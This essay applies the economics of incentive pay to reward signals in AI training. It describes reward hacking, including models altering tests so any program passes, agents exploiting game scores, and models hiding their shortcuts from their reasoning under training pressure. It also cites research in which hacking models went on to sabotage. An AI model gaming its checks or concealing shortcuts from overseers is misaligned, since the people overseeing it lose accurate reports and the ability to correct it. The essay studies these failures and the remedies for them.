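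### The cost of changing the rules

Staff will keep looking for new tricks, and constantly revising the scheme in response has both a benefit and a drawback. Gong and colleagues cite work by Courty and Marschke on how an organisation learns where a measure is vulnerable and improves it, and work by Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole on what an organisation loses when it cannot commit itself to a scheme. People who expect every good result to lead to new rules will hold back effort, as they do under the ratchet effect.

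Employees also need time to learn each revision. If 500 employees each spend two hours learning a new scheme, at $30 an hour, the revision costs $30,000. If the old trick cost the company $5,000 a month, the revision pays for itself in six months. But if staff find an equally costly trick every three months, each revision saves only $15,000, and the company would do better to tolerate some gaming or drop the bonus.

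Frequent changes to the scheme also make gaming harder to detect. A class whose scores jump and then fall back is suspicious only if the tests are comparable, and a company that redefines a "sale" every quarter can't tell whether sales rose because performance improved or because the definition changed.

An employer can limit these problems by reviewing the scheme on a fixed date, perhaps once a year, and saying in advance what may change. It might reserve the right to close loopholes, add checks and redefine the measure, but promise not to penalise good results achieved honestly. It should pay bonuses earned under the old rules unless somebody obtained them by fraud. It should act on dangerous or dishonest practices immediately, without waiting for the next review.

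The employer should also pilot the revision, as it would a new scheme. The Chinese company staggered its change by accident, but the staggered timing made it possible to learn that most of the lost queries had been worthless.

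## Applying the lessons to reward signals for AI systems

Companies face a version of the same problem when they train AI systems. In reinforcement learning, a developer scores each attempt a system makes at a task, and training adjusts the system to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score is the reward signal. AI researchers have borrowed economists' models of pay to study reward signals, but training differs from paying people in ways that affect which lessons apply.

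### How a reward signal works

Suppose a developer is training a system to write programs, and scores each attempt 1 if the program passes a set of tests and 0 if it fails. The system makes four attempts at a problem and scores 0, 0, 1 and 1. Training then makes the two attempts above the average of 0.5 more likely and the two below it less likely. When a test can't check the work, people or another AI model may score the answers instead.

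Suppose one of the passing attempts solved the problem, while the other altered the tests so that any program would pass, which is a form of reward hacking. Both scored 1, so training strengthens both equally. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites a textbook example of a robot vacuum cleaner that earns a reward for cleaning up dirt and does best by dumping the same dirt and cleaning it again. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a real case in which OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game, and the system scored highly by circling around the targets without finishing the race.

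### What carries over from pay

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a reward signal to an employment contract because both leave out things that matter, for similar reasons. Nobody can foresee every situation, and spelling out even the foreseeable ones takes too much work. Contracts must also leave out anything a court can't verify, just as reward signals must leave out anything engineers don't know how to score. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that designers should expect any reward signal to be flawed and look for the least harmful one, as economists do with contracts.

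Designers can limit the harm by weakening the reward for what is easy to measure, as Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend for pay. It is fairly easy to reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but hard to reward it for letting other drivers merge. A weaker reward for arriving quickly may therefore produce better driving overall.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also suggest a counterpart to the taxi driver who pays a fee and keeps the fares. A system that labels photographs on a social network could earn rewards for the network's size and advertising revenue as well as for correct labels. But thousands of other things affect revenue, so one label would barely change the reward, much as one employee's work barely changes a company-wide bonus. Training would need a huge number of attempts to detect the label's effect.

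### What does not carry over

Pay gives a worker, who already has her own aims, a reason to act. If a bonus ends, she can go back to working as she did before. Training, by contrast, changes what an AI system tends to do, and those tendencies remain after the training and scoring end. A developer who discovers a flaw in a reward signal therefore has to undo its effects as well as stop using it.

In 2016 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought this difference made the AI problem simpler in one respect. Employees have their own desires, whereas an AI system would go wrong only because its designer had failed to describe the right reward. The 2018 paper argues more cautiously that once a system has begun training on a flawed reward, its goals may conflict with the designer's, and it may act strategically.

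People also follow laws and customs at work that their contracts don't mention. Someone who earns a fee for each box she carries across a room will walk around a vase in her path, because she knows that breaking it could cost her money, harm her reputation or disturb her peace of mind. A robot that earns a reward only for boxes will knock the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI systems need some way to consult the same laws and customs. Today's language models start with an advantage over the robot because they learn a lot about such customs from human writing, but training on a narrow score may still teach them to ignore those customs.

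Other parts of the theory of pay carry over to varying degrees.

| In a workplace | In training |
|---|---|
| People dislike risky pay, so employers have to compensate them for luck. | Nobody has to compensate a system for a noisy score, but noise means that training needs more attempts. |
| Workers choose their jobs and quit. | Systems do neither. The developer chooses which version to keep, and one who chooses by score alone may keep the best hacker. |
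| A target that people can't reach has no effect. | If no attempt earns a reward, training has nothing to strengthen. |
| People hold back if good results bring harder targets. | A system would have to foresee how its developer will change the reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield raise this possibility for more advanced systems. |

### A multitask model of training

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory to AI directly. In their model, a system divides a fixed amount of effort between several qualities of its work. Each quality has a true weight, w, which is its value to the designer, and a reward, r, which is zero if the evaluation misses it. A number between 0 and 1, λ, stands for how far the reward drives the system's behaviour, as opposed to the designer's real goal, which the system has partly absorbed.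 The system then acts as if each quality were worth λ·r + (1 − λ)·w. Dividing this by the true weight gives an index of distortion:

D = λ·r/w + (1 − λ)

Suppose a system writes research summaries, and the designer cares equally about polish, accuracy and admitting doubt, so w is 1 for each. The judge that scores the summaries gives polish a reward of 5 and accuracy 1.5, and doesn't detect whether a summary admits doubt. Let λ be 0.5, and let each quality improve with the square root of the effort spent on it. The system does best by its own weights when an extra unit of effort adds the same value on every quality, so the effort it spends on each is proportional to D².

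| Quality | Reward r | Index D | D² | Share of effort | Ideal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | 5 | 3 | 9 | 83% | 33% |
| Accuracy | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.56 | 14% | 33% |
| Admitting doubt | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2% | 33% |

Compared with an even split, the judge's score is 37% higher and the true value of the summaries is 17% lower.

Wang and Huang prove that a system puts too little effort into qualities that earn no reward, and the example is consistent with this. But they are wrong to claim that a quality gets more than its ideal share of effort whenever its D is above 1. Accuracy has a D of 1.25 and gets less than half its ideal share, because polish has a much higher D and draws on the same effort. The split depends only on relative weights, and in this example a quality gets too much only if its D exceeds 1.9.

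The mistake matters because Wang and Huang recommend using the index to find problems before releasing a system. A developer who took 1.25 to mean too much effort on accuracy might cut the reward for accuracy from 1.5 to 1, which would reduce accuracy's share of effort from 14% to 10%. Cutting the reward for polish from 5 to 1.5 would be better. Polish and accuracy would then each get 46% of the effort, the share for admitting doubt would rise to 7%, and the loss of value would shrink from 17% to 6%.

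Wang and Huang point out that developers can often calculate how strongly a reward model responds to each quality, whereas an employer can only guess how staff will interpret a bonus scheme. But the index also requires the true weights, and developers can't assign a weight to a quality they haven't thought of. Those omissions may be the most damaging.

### Is reward hacking inevitable?

Wang and Huang call reward hacking a structural equilibrium that better engineering can't remove. Their proof is about systems neglecting qualities that aren't rewarded, which is closer to distortion than to gaming. In their model, a system can polish a summary too much, but it can't alter the tests that determine its reward.

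Even for neglect, the result depends on the assumption that every evaluation leaves out some quality entirely. They defend this by saying that an evaluation produces fewer numbers than there are qualities, and that a single overall score is the worst case. But a single score can depend on many qualities. If the judge gave one score that counted polish, accuracy and admitting doubt equally, D would be 1 for all three and the system would divide its effort evenly. Real judges seldom weigh everything correctly, but that does not follow from how many numbers they produce.

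The result also requires λ to be above zero, because a system that had fully adopted the designer's goal would not neglect any quality, even one the evaluation missed. Wang and Huang accept that a system neglects an unrewarded quality less when work on a rewarded one also improves it, as seems to have happened in Andhra Pradesh's schools.

An inevitable loss may also be very small. If the judge gave polish and accuracy a reward of 1 each and still ignored doubt, and λ were 0.1, the summaries would lose only about 0.1% of their value. The loss in this model is also relative to an ideal system, so a system that falls short may still be much better than it was before training.

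Wang and Huang expect the problem to grow as systems use more tools, such as search engines, calendars and payment services. Each tool adds something to check, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If a fifth of pairs interact, 10 tools create 19 things to check and 100 tools create 1,090. A developer who can run only one check per tool would cover 53% of them with 10 tools but only 9% with 100. This calculation treats every interaction as equally important and assumes that each needs its own check, but testing whether the system booked the right flight covers the search, the calendar and the payment together.

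### A good score and falling accuracy

Judging how bad reward hacking is in practice requires evidence from training. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes training a language model to answer questions with a search tool. The reward was the sum of five parts. The model earned points for an answer that matched the correct one and for using words from the passages it had found. It lost points for searching too many times, repeating searches and using the tool incorrectly.

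Verma also tested the model on separate questions that did not affect the reward. After 500 training steps, it answered about 26.8% of these exactly right. After 1,000 steps, the reward was about 0.50, but accuracy had fallen to 19.9%. Training broke down completely around step 1,302. Verma suspected that a length limit was cutting answers short and doubled the limit, but training broke down again at about step 1,416.

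The flaw was that wrong answers could still earn points for good behaviour. The example below compares a careful model with a showy one that gets fewer answers right but earns more points for behaviour. A correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0.

| | Correct answers | Behaviour points per answer | Reward when the parts add up | Reward when only correct answers earn behaviour points |
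|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful model | 30% | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Showy model | 20% | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

The last column uses Verma's solution, which multiplies the behaviour points by a factor that is zero for a wrong answer and rises to 0.73 for a perfect one. Verma reports that this stopped the hacking. A run without the factor did worse. Rewarding accuracy alone did not work either, because the model made needless searches and training collapsed by about step 600.

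These runs come from one practitioner, and results can vary a good deal when the same training is repeated. The solution also needs a model that gets some answers right. If nearly every answer is wrong, the behaviour points almost never count, and the model is in the same position as the weaker call-centre agents who could not reach the bonus score.

An employer could apply the same idea by paying a help desk for speed only on repairs that last. With a separate speed bonus, technicians could earn it on repairs that fail.

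### Tests in small grids

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, used simple games in which a system moves around a grid, and recorded both the measured and intended results. In a version of the boat race, the system earns points for crossing arrows in the right direction, but the intended result is to complete laps. In another game, a shortcut crosses a square that carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present, but the intended result includes the penalty every time.

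Some language models exploited these flaws without any training on the games. GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth over a single arrow, while a version of Qwen3 that reasons at length completed laps. The researchers had not told the models the goal of the games, which may explain some of the poor results. When they told another version of Qwen3 to complete laps, its score on the intended goal rose from −9 to 22, still well below the 48 that the reasoning version reached without that instruction.

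The researchers then trained four smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The results for the two largest were roughly as follows.

| Game and model | Measured result | Intended result | Best possible intended result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short cut, 7 billion (two of three runs) | 25 | 10 | 40 |
| Short cut, 14 billion | 40 | 25 | 40 |
| Boat race, 7 and 14 billion | 22 | 0 | 50 |

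Before training, all these models scored near the bottom on both measures, with no comparable gap between the two scores. Training opened the gap, but in the short-cut game it also improved the intended result. A developer who looked only at the gap would miss that improvement, and one who looked only at the measured result would overestimate it.

Çağatan and Zhao trace the failure to a lack of exploration. The models were good enough to find an easy source of points immediately, and training strengthened that behaviour before they had tried anything better. Scoring individual moves instead of whole games didn't help, and neither did letting the models see more of their past moves. Prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed the short cut. A mild bonus for varied behaviour had no effect on the short cut, and a strong one made the models incoherent.

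Training with rewards can strengthen only what the system does, whereas a manager can explain a better method to a worker who has never tried it. This limit also weakens the 2016 view that describing the right reward would be enough. In one game, the measured and intended results were identical, and the goal was to cross an island without falling into the water. The smaller models headed straight for the water, because drowning ended the game and so lost them fewer points than wandering around. Training worked for models of every size in another game, where the measured and intended results were also identical but the layout changed after training.

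These results show that a better reward and better exploration solve different problems. They come from small models in artificial games, so they don't tell us how often the strongest current systems would behave this way.

### When training hides the problem

Developers can often read the reasoning a model writes while working towards an answer, and some of it openly discusses taking a shortcut. Penalising such discussion to discourage reward hacking can teach the model to stop mentioning its shortcuts while still taking them. Google estimated the effect of training on the reasoning by analysing an existing small run that was not part of any released model.

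Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26% over the run, while hacking-related words in the reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the pressure on reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the pressure caused the change.

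Suppose the signs of hacking are a good guide to the number of hacks, and there were 100 hacks at the start and 126 at the end. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell from 89 to 80. Anyone who counted only the mentioned hacks would have concluded that hacking was declining.

The store managers in Germany who had a bonus at stake also mentioned fewer problems, though probably for a different reason. In both cases, the organisation lost information it needed because it had attached a consequence to that information.

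*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This is evidence against the prediction that hacking must keep getting worse as systems gain more tools. But a fall in detected cheating is convincing only if the tests would also catch cheating that a model does not mention.

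Wang and Huang conjecture that a sufficiently capable system would work to make its output harder to evaluate, so greater capability could leave the designer worse off. They have not proved this, and Google's result does not test it, because in that case it was the developer's training that made the hacking harder to see.

### Checking the right outputs

The workplace remedy of auditing with an unrewarded measure also works well for AI systems. Verma found the fall in accuracy only by testing the model on questions that did not count towards its reward. Such a test stays useful only while the developer keeps it out of training. A developer who tries many versions of a model and releases the one with the best test result is indirectly rewarding performance on the test.

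Experts' time is expensive, so it matters which outputs they check. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) studied a model that writes medical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. An AI judge scored the notes for completeness, giving credit for vital signs such as blood pressure, but it did not detect when the model had made them up. Before training, only 1.6% of notes contained three or more invented vital signs, so a small sample of typical notes would probably contain none of the worst cases.

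The researchers used eight checked notes to rewrite the judge's instructions. In one version, they took typical notes from the original model. In the other, they trained a model on the flawed judge's score and took notes from that model, giving extra weight to rarer ones. Both versions made the notes more complete, but their effects on accuracy were very different.

| | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality score (0–1) |
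|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| After training, with typical notes checked | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| After training, with notes from the score-trained model checked | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Doctors would ideally have checked the notes, but a stronger AI model did so instead and may have missed some errors. In a second experiment, where the researchers knew the right answers, the judge rewarded a model for agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs. Before training, the model was wrong on 3.1% of questions. After 256 checks of typical answers, training still raised the error rate above 33%, but after 256 better-chosen checks it was 2.1%.

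An employer can use the same approach. Work done before a bonus starts contains few of the tricks the bonus will encourage, so an auditor should take many of the samples from people who have been earning it.

### Limiting how hard training pushes

Developers often penalise a system for drifting too far from the original model. This penalty resembles a weaker incentive, because it limits how much a flawed score can change behaviour. In Dandapanthula and colleagues' formula for its effect, training multiplies the probability of each output by e^(β·score), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Here e is about 2.718, and β is larger when the penalty is weaker.

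Suppose 3% of a model's notes contain invented facts. The table shows how that share changes if the judge mistakenly scores such notes one point above honest ones, and if it correctly scores them one point below.

| Strength of training, β | Judge prefers invented facts | Judge prefers honest notes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 3% | 3% |
| 1 | 8% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 19% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 63% | 0.06% |

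Training a model only lightly on a reward signal limits the damage if the signal is bad, but also gives up most of the benefit if it is good. The best training strength, like the best commission rate, depends on how much the designer trusts the measure.

A penalty on drift can have side effects. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* found that models trained with such a penalty still learned to hack, but wrote in their reasoning that they were solving the problem properly. A developer who uses the penalty therefore needs to inspect what a model did as well as what it wrote.

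### Teaching reasons instead of rewarding cases

Employers can explain why a job matters instead of paying for each part of it, as the consumer goods company did with its workshops about purpose. A developer might likewise teach a system the reasons for good behaviour instead of rewarding each instance of it.

The example of the robot and the vase shows why this might help. A developer could subtract points for every broken vase, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that perhaps nobody would care about the vase if the boxes held medical equipment that injured people urgently needed. If the vase were sacred, though, even the patients might object to breaking it. The penalty would be the same in both cases, but a system that had learned why people care about vases might tell the cases apart.

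An AI system might learn to give good reasons without acting on them, so a developer would have to check how it behaves in situations unlike those in training.

### Whether rewards can crowd out a model's other motives

Crowding out has no established counterpart in AI training. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, it depends partly on what people infer from the offer of a reward. In the training described here, the system receives no offer. It produces an attempt, and the training process adjusts the system according to the attempt's score.

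Wang and Huang's formula assumes that the weights on the reward and on the goal the system has absorbed add up to 1, so a higher λ raises the first and lowers the second. This may look like crowding out, but it results from the assumption. The basic model of pay treats the reward and the worker's own motives as separate amounts, so evidence is needed to tell whether one reduces the other.

Rewarding one behaviour can affect others. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* reports that MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained models on the company's real programming tasks, and that the models that learned to hack their rewards also misbehaved in other ways, including sabotage and cooperation with malicious users. The replication with openly available models consistently produced reward hacking, but other misbehaviour followed only in some tests.

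The laundry's punctuality award seems to have made reliable workers resentful, whereas in Anthropic's experiment the training rewarded the cheating itself, and cheating then spread. Telling the model during training that the hack was acceptable was one of the remedies that worked, which suggests that the effect depends partly on what the behaviour implies in its context. That is a little closer to the explanations of crowding out, but it does not show that rewarding good behaviour weakens a model's existing tendency to behave well.

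A developer could start with a model that already admits doubt reliably and train two copies on the same tasks, giving only one a small reward for admitting doubt. If the rewarded copy then admitted doubt less often than the other in unfamiliar situations, the result would resemble crowding out.
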